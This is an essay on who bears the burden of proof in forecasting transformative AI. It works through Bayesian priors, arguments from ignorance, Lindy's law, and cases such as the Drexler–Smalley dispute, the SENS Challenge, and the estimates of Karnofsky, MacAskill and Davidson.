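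A sceptic who says "you haven't convinced me that AI will transform society" owes no proof, but one who says "AI will level off before it transforms society" has made a forecast and owes as much proof as someone who expects transformation. Sceptics can easily switch between the two positions, basing their plans on the forecast but claiming only to be unconvinced when someone asks for reasons.

Another rule places the burden on whoever departs from the accepted view. The English logician Richard Whately gave the classic statement of it in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1836). He argued that change is not good in itself, so anyone who wants to alter an institution should justify the change. Similarly, people cannot be expected to give up a prevailing belief until they hear a reason to.

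Whately did not think that a presumption makes a claim more probable. Courts presume prisoners innocent, but this does not mean that most of them are. His examples show how little a presumption has to do with truth. The burden of proof was on Christianity's preachers when the religion was new and moved to its critics once it was established. An Anglican and a Presbyterian can each claim a presumption in favour of their own church. Someone who wants to abolish a restriction can answer the presumption against change with a presumption against restrictions.

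Forecasters can choose which view to treat as the accepted one. It might be that life in 2050 will be much like life now, or that computers will keep improving. *On the Normativity of Presumptions* quotes an old objection to Whately, that nobody has the authority to say which presumptions are fair outside institutions with special rules.

A strong presumption can also delay acceptance of a true idea. Doctors used to believe that stomach acid caused ulcers. According to a FutureLearn online course, researchers who blamed a bacterium tested antibiotics against the standard treatment in a double-blind trial in 1988 and got clear results. The US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994. The course quotes critics who think scientists had put too heavy a burden of proof on the bacterial theory.

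People who place the burden on whoever claims that something exists usually cite Bertrand Russell's teapot. Russell (1952), in *Is There a God?*, imagined someone claiming that a china teapot orbits the sun between Earth and Mars, too small for any telescope to detect. Nobody could disprove this, but it would be absurd to conclude that nobody may doubt it. (A magazine had commissioned the essay from Russell and praised it, but for unknown reasons never printed it.)

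Russell used his teapot to answer people who treat the lack of a disproof as a reason to believe. He did not show that a claim is improbable just because it is unproven. The teapot is improbable because people make teapots on Earth and nobody has put one into orbit around the sun. Anyone who says that superintelligence, or a barrier to it, is improbable needs similar background knowledge to show it.

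The table shows how a change of wording moves the burden under each rule.

| The burden falls on whoever ... | Wording that burdens the person who expects transformation | Wording that burdens the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| asserts something | "AI will transform society." | "AI will level off before it transforms society." |
| departs from the accepted view | "The future will be unlike anything in history." | "A trend that has lasted for years is about to end." |
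| claims that something exists | "There is a way to build superintelligence by 2100." | "There is a barrier that will stop people from building it by 2100." |

*Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness* discusses the philosopher William Lycan's rule that anyone who says something is impossible, when it is not obviously so, owes an argument. The rule applies to a sceptic who says that nobody could ever build superintelligence. It also applies to an enthusiast who calls superintelligence inevitable, since that amounts to saying that a future without it is impossible. But the rule only works against extreme claims, so it doesn't settle who owes an argument when one person puts the chance at 20 percent and another at 60 percent.

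The same paper distinguishes the burden of having evidence from the burden of providing it. If you say that dinosaurs are extinct, nobody normally asks you for evidence, but someone who denied it would have to explain why. These uneven burdens save time, because people cannot re-argue everything they know. You still need evidence for your belief, even if nobody asks to see it. A sceptic can therefore fairly ask an enthusiast to give evidence first, but still needs reasons for expecting a near limit.

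### Whether weighing evidence needs a burden

In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued that theorists had borrowed the burden of proof from law too hastily. A court has to give judgment, but people discussing whether something is true often want only to know how strongly to believe it. An argument that raises their estimate of its probability from 10 to 20 percent is useful to them, even though it crosses no threshold. If two people have heard the same evidence and both arrive at 30 percent, knowing which of them had the burden of proof would give neither a reason to change that estimate.

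Walton and Fabrizio Macagno replied in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010), using an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. A wants M to invest in A's property, and B opposes it. If M stays in doubt, M keeps the money, and B gets the desired result without saying anything. The burden is therefore on A, as it would be on a plaintiff in court.

This example supports Hahn and Oaksford more than it refutes them, because M has to decide what to do with some money. If someone asks M only how likely the property is to rise in value, M can say "about 40 percent" and no burden of proof is needed. Walton and Macagno partly recognise this, since they describe the conversation as starting with a choice of action and turning into an argument about a fact. They are more convincing about the need to keep a discussion in order. If people do not settle at the start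 what each is defending, they can pass the burden back and forth without reaching a conclusion.

Walton's earlier paper describes a fairer way to score a debate. On a Canadian television programme, *The Great Debate*, the audience voted before and after hearing two speakers, and the side that gained votes won. If 20 percent of an audience expected AI to transform society before the debate and 35 percent did afterwards, the side arguing for that view would win even though most of the audience still disagreed. Like a Bayes factor, this method measures how much the arguments changed people's minds, so neither side benefits from starting with the more popular view.

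### A dispute about superintelligence by 2100

Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician in Gothenburg, wrote the clearest account of two people demanding proof in opposite directions. In May 2016 two local colleagues, the computer scientist Devdatt Dubhashi and the computational linguist Shalom Lappin, gave a seminar that attacked his book *Here Be Dragons* and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. All three men agreed that superintelligence is possible in principle, but they disagreed about whether people could build it within a century or so. Häggström stated the alternatives as two hypotheses:

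- H1: superintelligence is hard, and human technology will not achieve it by 2100, except perhaps by extreme luck.
- H2: superintelligence is relatively easy, and is within reach by 2100 if technological progress continues unhampered.

According to Häggström, Dubhashi and Lappin treated H1 as correct until somebody refuted it by building a superintelligence. They dismissed all the evidence for H2 as showing "mere logical possibility". For example, after mentioning one possible complication, they rejected Kurzweil's whole idea of scanning a human brain and copying its structure to faster hardware.

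Häggström then imagined an opponent who makes the opposite demand. This opponent argues that if H2 is false, there must be some reason, such as a mathematical proof that finding a superintelligent design requires searching through an astronomical number of candidates. Until someone demonstrates such an obstacle, the opponent says, everyone should accept H2, and arguments for H1 show only that H1 is logically possible. Häggström thinks this demand is exactly as arbitrary as his colleagues' and that people should treat the two hypotheses symmetrically.

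He called both attitudes "vulgopopperian", after a crude version of Karl Popper's philosophy of science. Popper pointed out that a single black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. This difference is about what observations can settle, and it doesn't make the claim probable before anyone has seen a black swan. Europeans who believed all swans were white until they saw an Australian black swan had been wrong all along.

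Häggström's argument for symmetry is sound if symmetry means only that each side has to give reasons, and that neither can win by pointing out that the other has no conclusive proof. It does not imply that H1 and H2 are equally probable, and Häggström said he had no strong opinion about which was true.

In *AI Dangers* (2017), Dubhashi and Lappin argued that faster chips do not imply equally fast progress in AI. They said that nearly all the recent advances had come from training on large amounts of labelled data, and had been in narrow tasks such as recognising images. They also noted that researchers had mapped the whole nervous system of a nematode worm by 2006 but still understood little about how its simple brain works. Dubhashi and Lappin concluded that the probability of superintelligence in the foreseeable future was "exceedingly small", and said that most leading AI researchers agreed.

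These arguments are about the evidence and deserve an answer based on the evidence, but they do not support so strong a conclusion. The same article says that a meaningful probability is difficult to calculate and that AI, unlike climate change or gene editing, is too immature for credible risk assessment. Immaturity is a reason for wide uncertainty, and someone who cannot estimate a probability has little basis for calling it tiny. Several of the arguments are also out of date, because language models learn mostly from unlabelled text and can do many kinds of task, including some AI research.

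The argument continued on Facebook, where someone asked Dubhashi whether H2 might deserve attention even if its probability was small. He answered that he also ignored the non-zero probability of a black hole appearing at the particle physics laboratory CERN and destroying the world. Häggström replied that physicists had published strong arguments for why that probability is small, while his colleagues had only a hunch about H2. Dubhashi then asked whether people have to calculate the probability of every crazy scenario before they may call other things more pressing. They don't, and it is reasonable to ignore a scenario until someone gives a reason to take it seriously. But two books that Dubhashi and Lappin had read already contained such reasons.

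### A heavier burden for one side

Some writers still think that one side has more to prove. In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) divide the debate into transformationalists, who expect AI to change society profoundly, and sceptics. They conclude that transformationalists face a high argumentative burden. They say that to justify a belief that human-level AI is coming, one must argue that intelligence is possible without biology and that people could recognise it, that history follows much the same pattern over the long term, and that technology will continue to progress exponentially.

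Someone can expect transformation without accepting all of this. A machine that did the work of scientists and engineers would change society whether or not philosophers called it intelligent. Progress doesn't have to be exponential either, as Eth and Davidson show with an example in which growth slows but remains rapid.

The high burden of proof is fairer for what Fisher and Severini call strong transformationalism, the view that the change is inevitable, because anyone who holds that view has to be certain of every premise. Fisher and Severini attribute it to Kurzweil, among others, and contrast it with Bostrom's weaker view that the change is likely. They also worry that belief in inevitability makes companies and governments race to be first, which helps bring the change about. That is a good reason to be careful about spreading the belief, but it isn't evidence that the belief is false.

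Fisher and Severini divide sceptics similarly. Strong sceptics think that nobody can make useful long-range predictions about technology, while weak sceptics make predictions of their own. The physicist Theodore Modis, a weak sceptic, has fitted many logistic curves, which level off, to past growth and criticises Kurzweil for using exponentials. In 2005 Modis fitted a logistic curve to internet use and expected it to settle at around 72 percent. About 92 percent of Americans now use the internet. Fisher and Severini say that assuming growth will level off needs as much scrutiny as assuming it will be exponential. By that standard, sceptics who forecast a ceiling also have a substantial burden of proof. Strong sceptics avoid this burden, but they can't claim to know that AI will not transform society.

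### When a lack of evidence is evidence

"Nobody has built it" and "nobody has found an obstacle" are both arguments from ignorance, in which someone concludes that a claim is false because nobody has shown it to be true, or true because nobody has shown it to be false. Logic textbooks usually list this as a fallacy, but people often reason this way sensibly. Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005), in *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, contrast the silly conclusion that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't with the conclusion that a drug is safe because nobody has found side effects, which can be quite reasonable if somebody has tested the drug properly.

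Bayes' rule explains the difference. Let d be the probability that people would have found an obstacle by now if there were one. If they never report an obstacle that isn't there, then:

odds of no obstacle, given that none has been found = odds beforehand × 1 ÷ (1 − d)

If nobody has looked for an obstacle, the lack of a known one does not change the odds that none exists. If a search had an even chance of finding an existing obstacle, its failure doubles those odds. If the search had a 90 percent chance, its failure multiplies them by ten.

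An enthusiast might argue that AI probably has no near limit because nobody has found one. The strength of this argument depends on how likely researchers were to have found such a limit by now if it existed. For a forecaster who starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance of a near limit, the lack of a discovery raises the probability that there is none to only 56 percent if researchers had a 20 percent chance of finding it, but to 91 percent if they had a 90 percent chance. That chance varies with the kind of limit. Engineers can calculate how much heat a chip will produce long before they build it, so they would probably have found a nearby limit of that sort. A limit on what a training method can achieve might not become visible until models were close to it.

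The sceptic's version works the same way. Suppose another forecaster gives H2 a 50 percent chance before considering that nobody has built a superintelligence. If H2 is true, there was perhaps a 5 percent chance that someone would have built one by the end of 2026, so the lack of one lowers the probability of H2 only to 49 percent. This makes the sceptic's argument nearly worthless now. But suppose there is still no superintelligence in 2060, after decades of unhampered work, and the forecaster had expected a 60 percent chance of one by then if H2 were true. The probability would then fall from 50 to 29 percent, which would make the argument fairly strong.

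Hahn and colleagues' full formula also accounts for false alarms. Suppose a test detects 70 percent of toxic drugs and correctly clears 95 percent of safe ones, and that half of all drugs are toxic. A drug the test flags as toxic is then 93 percent likely to be toxic, while a drug it clears is only 76 percent likely to be safe. Positive evidence is stronger here because the test rarely raises a false alarm. Announcements that AI has hit a wall are less like this test, since several have turned out to be wrong.

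People seem somewhat sensitive to these differences. In one experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated, from 0 to 10, how convinced a character should be. Arguments for a positive conclusion averaged 4.53, and arguments for a negative one averaged 4.27. The reliability of the source mattered much more, with averages of 5.58 for good sources and 3.21 for poor ones.

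Hahn and colleagues also show that a lack of evidence against something can occasionally support it. Suppose the organiser of a staff picnic tells you that Smith hasn't said he isn't coming. This is no evidence that he is coming if nobody has replied to the invitation yet, but if everyone has replied, he must be coming. The inference depends on how complete the organiser's information is. A railway timetable lists every stop, so the train doesn't stop at a station that isn't listed. Nobody has a comparable list of the limits on AI or of the ways to build it.

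An argument from ignorance can also be unfair because it counts the lack of good arguments on only one side. Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that, under fairly weak conditions, failing to find a good argument for a hypothesis makes it less probable. They then raise an objection to their own result: for the same reason, failing to find a good argument against the hypothesis makes it more probable. Someone who mentions only one of these failures leaves out relevant evidence. Alexander's remark that nobody has a compelling argument for putting AI's ceiling at any particular point has this weakness if he uses it to support a high ceiling.

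People sometimes have to act as if a claim is true before they know whether it is. Tuzet (2015) distinguishes between using an argument from ignorance to decide how to act and using it to find out what is true. Walton's example is a man who picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were loaded, but his ignorance doesn't make it more likely to be loaded.

### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

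Drexler's plans for molecular manufacturing led to a long public argument about who had to prove what. In his 1992 book *Nanosystems*, he calculated how machines might build products by positioning reactive molecules precisely. Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, answered in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that robots of this kind would never exist.

Smalley gave two reasons why a machine could not build molecules atom by atom. A chemical reaction involves perhaps five to fifteen atoms around the place where the bond forms. To control them all, the machine would need many tiny fingers, which would not fit because they would also be made of atoms. He called this the problem of fat fingers. The second problem, sticky fingers, was that an atom would often bond to the finger holding it and could not then be released.

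Smalley took on a burden of proof when he claimed that assemblers were impossible, and he tried to meet it with these objections. Drexler and several colleagues replied that he had refuted a machine nobody had proposed. They said an assembler would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, where the surrounding structure would guide the reaction. It would not need fingers to grip each atom, just as enzymes and ribosomes don't.

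In December 2003 Chemical & Engineering News published an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but pointed out that they work in water, and that living things do not make steel or silicon chips. Building those would require a kind of chemistry that Smalley thought did not exist. Drexler answered that his machines would use neither enzymes nor water and would guide the molecules mechanically. In his last letter, Smalley complained that Drexler and his supporters had frightened children with stories of self-replicating robots.

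Drexler and Smalley each had a fair demand, but their letters kept switching between two claims, that physics allows assemblers and that people can build them. Drexler was right that Smalley had not shown assemblers to be physically impossible, and Smalley was right that calculations about a finished machine do not show which reactions to use or how to make the first tools.

The US National Research Council reviewed the dispute at the request of Congress and sided with neither man in its 2006 report, *A Matter of Size*. The council said that theorists could calculate what such manufacturing systems might do, but that nobody could yet reliably predict their speed, their error rates or the range of reactions they could eventually carry out, or say which line of research would lead to them. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.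 This required people who wanted money for assemblers to provide evidence, without treating their idea as false in the meantime.

Chemists have since made molecular machines, though none that Drexler would call an assembler. In 2013 David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a ring-shaped molecule that moves along a molecular thread and joins amino acids in the order it meets them. It is very slow and makes only short chains. Three other chemists won the 2016 Nobel Prize for molecular machines, including a light-driven motor. Physicists can also use the tip of a microscope to move single atoms and form particular bonds, usually on a very cold surface in a vacuum.

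Twenty years without an assembler is strong evidence against predictions that one would exist by now, but weaker evidence against the idea itself, because governments spent most of their nanotechnology budgets on new materials, electronics and medicine. In the formula, d was low because few people were looking.

### The SENS Challenge

The dispute about ageing is unusual because someone offered money for meeting the burden of proof and appointed judges. Aubrey de Grey, a British computer scientist turned theorist of ageing, argued that doctors could keep people young by repairing seven kinds of damage in the body, for example by removing worn-out cells and dissolving deposits of waste protein. He called the plan Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence, or SENS, and said that the first person to live to 1,000 might already be alive.

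Many specialists thought the plan too silly to discuss. In July 2005 MIT's magazine Technology Review challenged them to show this, offering $20,000 to any molecular biologist working on ageing who could demonstrate that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". The magazine and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had helped to found, each provided half of the money. The judges were the roboticist Rodney Brooks, the geneticist Craig Venter, the former Microsoft executive Nathan Myhrvold, the physicist and doctor Anita Goel, and Vikram Kumar, a doctor and software entrepreneur.

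Meanwhile, 28 researchers published a criticism in EMBO Reports. They wrote that none of de Grey's proposed therapies had ever extended the life of any organism, and that informed scientists had no respect for the programme as a whole. They placed the burden of proof on de Grey, whereas under the prize it fell on his critics.

Five groups entered, and three entries met the terms. The judges announced in July 2006 that nobody had won. They thought the best entry came from the geneticist Preston Estep and eight colleagues, who called SENS pseudoscience. The magazine paid this group $10,000. Myhrvold wrote that he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were correct, but that Estep's group had not proved them false. He considered SENS a collection of untested ideas that some people could find interesting and others were free to doubt.

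De Grey's supporters could easily make too much of this result, because the terms set such a high standard for the critics. An idea can be wrong and still deserve debate, so the critics would probably have failed even if SENS could never work. Suppose they had an 80 percent chance of failing if SENS was unworkable and a 95 percent chance if it was workable. Their failure then favours SENS by a Bayes factor of only about 1.2. Someone who had given SENS a 5 percent chance of working should have raised that to about 6 percent.

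Experiments have since tested parts of the plan. In 2016 researchers at the Mayo Clinic reported that removing worn-out, or senescent, cells from middle-aged mice made them live about a quarter longer. De Grey had proposed this repair, and the result partly answers the complaint that no organism had benefited. The results in people have been much weaker. In 2020 a drug meant to clear senescent cells from arthritic knees did no better than a placebo. Lecanemab, an antibody that removes one kind of protein deposit from the brain, slowed the decline of patients with early Alzheimer's disease by 27 percent over 18 months, and US regulators fully approved it in 2023. No trial has yet shown that repairing such damage slows human ageing as a whole.

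## Turning a burden of proof into a starting probability

People can state the burden of proof as a number instead of arguing about who has to prove a forecast. Someone who thinks a forecast needs a great deal of proof gives it a low prior probability, and Bayes' rule then determines how much evidence would be enough. The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry complain that sceptics and defenders of pseudoscience often shift the burden onto each other as a rhetorical move. But Pigliucci and Boudry think the concept can still be useful in many disputes, and that Bayesian decision theory can make it more rigorous.

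The amount of evidence follows from two choices:

Bayes factor needed = odds that would satisfy you ÷ prior odds

A claim's prior odds set the burden of proof, and the odds you require before accepting it are the standard of proof. A forecast with a prior of 1 in 1,000 has odds of 1 to 999, so it needs a Bayes factor of about 1,000 to reach even odds and about 19,000 to reach 95 percent. From a prior of 1 in 10, the same targets take factors of 9 and 171. A sceptic who names a prior and a target has fixed in advance how much evidence is enough and can't keep asking for more, but still has to say where the prior came from.

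### Extraordinary claims

People usually argue for a low prior by saying that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The idea goes back to criticism of miracles. In 1748 the Scottish philosopher David Hume considered what to believe if someone reported seeing a dead man come back to life. He compared the chance that the event had happened with the chance that the witness was lying or mistaken, and rejected whichever would be the greater miracle.

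Suppose an event has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. A witness would report it 99 percent of the time if it had happened and 1 percent of the time if it hadn't. The report has a Bayes factor of 99, which raises the event's probability to about 9 percent, so the report is still probably false even though the witness is very reliable.

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the modern wording in 1979, after the sociologist Marcello Truzzi had used a similar phrase. Deming (2016), in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?*, objects that Sagan never defined "extraordinary". People have since used the saying to discredit research on anomalies and to raise doubts about well-supported mainstream hypotheses. In Deming's view, a claim is not extraordinary just because it is new or contradicts a consensus. He also says that extraordinary evidence is a very large number of observations,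 not a special kind of evidence.

Under Bayes' rule, ten independent observations, each only twice as probable if a claim is true as if it is false, together multiply the claim's odds by 1,024. But if a single mistake could have produced all ten, they provide little more evidence than one would. Several AI forecasts that all extrapolate the same benchmark have this weakness.

Sceptics often make this demand of people who predict superintelligence or an AI catastrophe. Thorstad begins his case against an intelligence explosion with it, and in 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen said the fear that AI will kill everyone was unscientific and asked for a testable hypothesis. People who hold such fears may feel this pressure. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions, and the premises behind them, from interviews about AI on Lex Fridman's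 podcast. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises and optimistic ones on 5.47. The paper suggests that pessimists may have felt compelled to argue at greater length, though the difference is small.

Koçak and colleagues also found that opponents rarely disagreed about present facts. The AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, agree on the current state of the technology but disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure. Each could call the other's forecast extraordinary, so they need a way to set a prior that doesn't depend on which forecast sounds stranger.

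### Karnofsky's list of reasons for doubt

In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, tried to find a starting probability for transformative AI. He put the chance at more than 10 percent by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He knew many people would find this too wild to believe, as he once had.

Karnofsky thought this reaction usually comes from a simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely, whatever the arguments for it. "My startup is going to be the next Google" sounds wild because hardly any startups turn into Google. The claim therefore has a low prior, and the founder has to explain what is different about this startup. Karnofsky went through similar reasons to doubt his own forecast.

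| Reason for doubt | Karnofsky's assessment |
|---|---|
| Hardly any century can be the most important one | A prior of about 1 in 1,000 for this century |
| Researchers have tried for decades and failed | A prior of 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100 |
| The world economy does not change that fast | A reason to doubt dates before 2036, but growth has sped up over the long run |
| People have overhyped AI before | A weak reason, since the worst hype ended in 1973 |
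| Many people think their own cause is hugely important | Depends on whether the arguments are better than theirs |
| No expert consensus supports the forecast | None contradicts it, because no field studies the question |

Only the first two reasons come with a number, and the second number is not far below Karnofsky's own forecast. Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* prints a 2022 message in which he says such calculations are mainly a reply to people who see a giant burden of proof. He did not see how anyone could put the chance of transformative AI this century much below one in three. He based that lower limit on other evidence, including surveys of experts and estimates of how much computing power transformative AI would need.

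### The most important century

The first reason in the table produces by far the lowest prior. Karnofsky gave a 15 to 30 percent chance that this century is the most important one, because AI might replace humans as the main force in world events and perhaps determine the future of a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy. But humans have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If they last as long again, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

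Karnofsky answered that there are reasons to think this century is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and anyone who expects civilisation to last billions more years must think that people alive now are among the very first. He thought it reasonable to expect the launch of a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries, which gives each century a chance of about 1 in 1,000. Raising that to 15 or 30 percent still requires a Bayes factor of about 180 or 430, respectively.

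He also distrusted any way of reasoning that would reliably lead people in the most important century to think they were not in it. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because everyone with a lottery ticket should expect to lose, even though the winner will be wrong. This expectation is a problem only if it stops the winner from checking the numbers.

The philosopher William MacAskill made the most detailed case for a low prior. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) examined the claim that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. He measured influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given amount of money or time now instead of investing it. He reasoned as if each person were a random draw from everyone who will ever live. If 100 trillion people are still to come, someone's prior chance of being among the million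 most influential is 1 in 100 million.

Raising that probability to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and on a common scale, 100 counts as decisive. MacAskill saw no reason to think that informal arguments about AI or extinction were millions of times stronger than such a trial.

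Ordinary evidence can sometimes overcome a very low prior. Any given order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet people who watch the cards being dealt are right to believe what they see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, suit by suit, the people watching should suspect that nobody shuffled the pack. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when there is a fairly likely alternative explanation for why it seems true. In this case the alternative is that people are reasoning badly. People notice events of their own time more easily than future ones, and those who want more work on extinction risks have a motive to think the risks are high.

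The philosopher Andreas Mogensen found a flaw in the prior itself. In *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), he points out that many people call the present critical because humanity might soon go extinct, whereas MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that it will not. When the number of future people is uncertain, the right prior is the average of the chances in the different cases, weighted by how likely each case is, and short futures contribute most to that average. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the present 7.7 billion people are the last. If they are, someone alive today has a 1 in 7,700 chance of being among the million most influential people from now on. This case alone makes the prior at least 1 in 77,000.

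That is about 13 trillion times higher than MacAskill's figure for a future with a trillion trillion people. The burden of proof is still substantial, since raising the probability to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 8,600.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to spreading the probability evenly over time. Some decisive events, such as extinction, can happen only once. If the chance of such an event is unknown but the same in each period, it is more likely to come early. Ord preferred to measure time in human lives, and about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now. This method gave him a prior of 2.5 to 5 percent. MacAskill replied that the result is very sensitive to the choice of reference class, and that the method would have implied that the most influential people had very probably lived already.

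MacAskill has since changed his emphasis. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice, he said he now took seriously the possibility of human-level AI within three to five years. He thought forecasts based on the causes at work had done better on the coronavirus, solar power and AI than forecasts based on broad historical trends, though he admitted he had not tested this formally. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because spending on AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. He acknowledged that superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, did not share many of his views.

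A few successful forecasts do not provide a Bayes factor of 10 million. If they change someone's mind, that person probably never had much confidence in the prior of 1 in 100 million.

The prior counts against transformative AI only if it would make this century the most important ever. AI that changed the world about as much as the industrial revolution might not do that. If farming and industry are the only two earlier changes of that size in the past 12,000 years, such changes have happened at a rate of a little under 2 percent a century.

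### Seventy years without success

Another way to set a prior is to ask how long people have been trying. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a conference at Dartmouth College launched the field. Each year this person learned only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI.

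Davidson began with a rule that the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. The rule treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumes at the start that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n failures and no successes:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

By the end of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance of success in 2021 was 1 in 66. The chance of failing in all 16 years up to 2036 was 65/66 × 66/67 × ... × 80/81, which simplifies to 65/81, or 80 percent. Laplace's rule therefore gave a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036.

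But the same rule would have given researchers a 50 percent chance of success in their first year and a 91 percent chance within ten years. If each trial lasted a month instead of a year, the chance within ten years would have been 99 percent. Davidson therefore replaced the initial 50 percent with a much lower first-trial probability, 1/N. In the version he prefers:

chance of success after n failures = 1 ÷ (N + n)

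To choose N, he looked at how often comparable projects succeed. For example, with made-up numbers, N should be about 61 if researchers solve a quarter of hard problems in computer science within 20 years. N should be above 100 if fewer than one technology per century changes work as much as AGI would. After making several such comparisons, he favoured values from 100 to 1,000, with 300 as his central estimate.

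With N at 300, the chance of AGI in 2021 was 1 in 364. The chance of no AGI from 2021 through 2036 was 363/379, which left about a 4 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

Calendar time may be the wrong thing to count, since far more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson's central estimate rose to 8 percent when he counted researchers' total working time instead, and to 15 percent when he counted computing power. Working time and computing power were both growing so fast that the next few years would contain many more trials. He combined the three measures, allowed for a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 percent for 2036 and 5 to 35 percent for 2100.

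Sixty-four years of failure had lowered the yearly chance of AGI only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so "people have been trying for decades" is a weak argument against it. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent must have expected, before the research began, that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) describes this model as a sequence of Bernoulli trials, like repeated tosses of one biased coin. Research differs from this because a failed year can produce results that make success easier the next year. Davidson also tried a model in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. It gave much lower chances in the early years, but after a few decades the two models' estimates were within a factor of two of each other.

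The more serious omission, which is deliberate, is that the person in isolation never learns what AI systems can do. By Davidson's own account, this made his near-term figures too high in 2021, because the best systems were still far from AGI, but it now makes them far too low. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. With N at 300 and 70 failures, Davidson's formula gives AGI a 1 in 370 chance of arriving in 2027. Raising that to even odds would take a Bayes factor of about 370.

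Recent progress provides much of that evidence, but it is better evidence about which century AGI will arrive in than about which year. Models that complete day-long software tasks are far more likely to exist in 2026 if AGI is a few years away than if it is a century away, but only a little more likely if AGI will arrive in 2027 than if it will arrive in 2032.

### How long a trend lasts

Lindy's law, the rule that a trend of unknown cause will last about as long as it already has, produces a prior from even less information. The astrophysicist Richard Gott gave the reasoning behind it in 1993. If you have no reason to think you are seeing something at a special moment, you are equally likely to be at any point in its lifetime. There is a 50 percent chance that you are in the first half, in which case it will last at least as long as it already has. The Berlin Wall was eight years old when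 Gott saw it in 1969. By the same reasoning, there was a 50 percent chance that it would last between 2 years 8 months and 24 years more, and it fell 20 years later.

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You* illustrates the rule with two geysers. A visitor should not expect a geyser that last erupted 100,000 years ago to erupt in the next hour, but one that erupted ten minutes ago is quite likely to. The rule gives a seven-year trend, such as AI progress since 2019, a 22 percent chance of ending within two years. The table shows how this probability changes with the start date.

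| Start date | Age in 2026 | Chance of ending within two years | Chance of lasting until 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (first reasoning models) | 2 years | 50% | 8% |
| 2019 (start of the "scaling era") | 7 years | 22% | 23% |
| 2017 (the essay's earlier alternative) | 9 years | 18% | 27% |
| 2012 (image-recognition contest) | 14 years | 13% | 37% |
| 1956 (Dartmouth conference) | 70 years | 3% | 74% |

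Alexander uses Lindy's law to place a burden of proof on anyone who claims that AI will never reach some worrying level. He thinks they should either present a model of what drives progress or explain why they don't use the law as their default. This is a fair challenge to someone who only says that all growth ends eventually. But people can have good reasons to reject the law without a complete model. Nobody expects a 90-year-old to live another 90 years, because we know how long people live. Similarly, if AI's progress depends on spending that grows faster than the economy, that spending growth has to end at some point, however long it has lasted.

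### Choosing between priors

Lindy's law can also be applied to the absence of something. Nobody has built AGI in the 70 years since 1956, so by this rule the chance that someone will build it by 2050 is 24 ÷ 94, or about 26 percent. Counting instead from the appearance of modern humans 300,000 years ago gives a chance of about 1 in 12,500. Changing only the start date changes the answer by a factor of about 3,000.

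Every event belongs to many classes, such as things AI researchers have attempted or things humans have never done, and the frequencies in those classes differ, so each class gives a different prior. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Occam's razor doesn't help us choose among these priors, since each takes only a sentence to describe.

We can use what we know about causes to rule out some of the classes. Hunter-gatherers were not trying to build AGI, so their failure to do so is hardly evidence that it is difficult. Measuring effort instead of time accounts for this. As Karnofsky notes, even if people had been implicitly working towards AGI since civilisation began 10,000 years ago, the coming decades would still contain a large share of all the research and computing.

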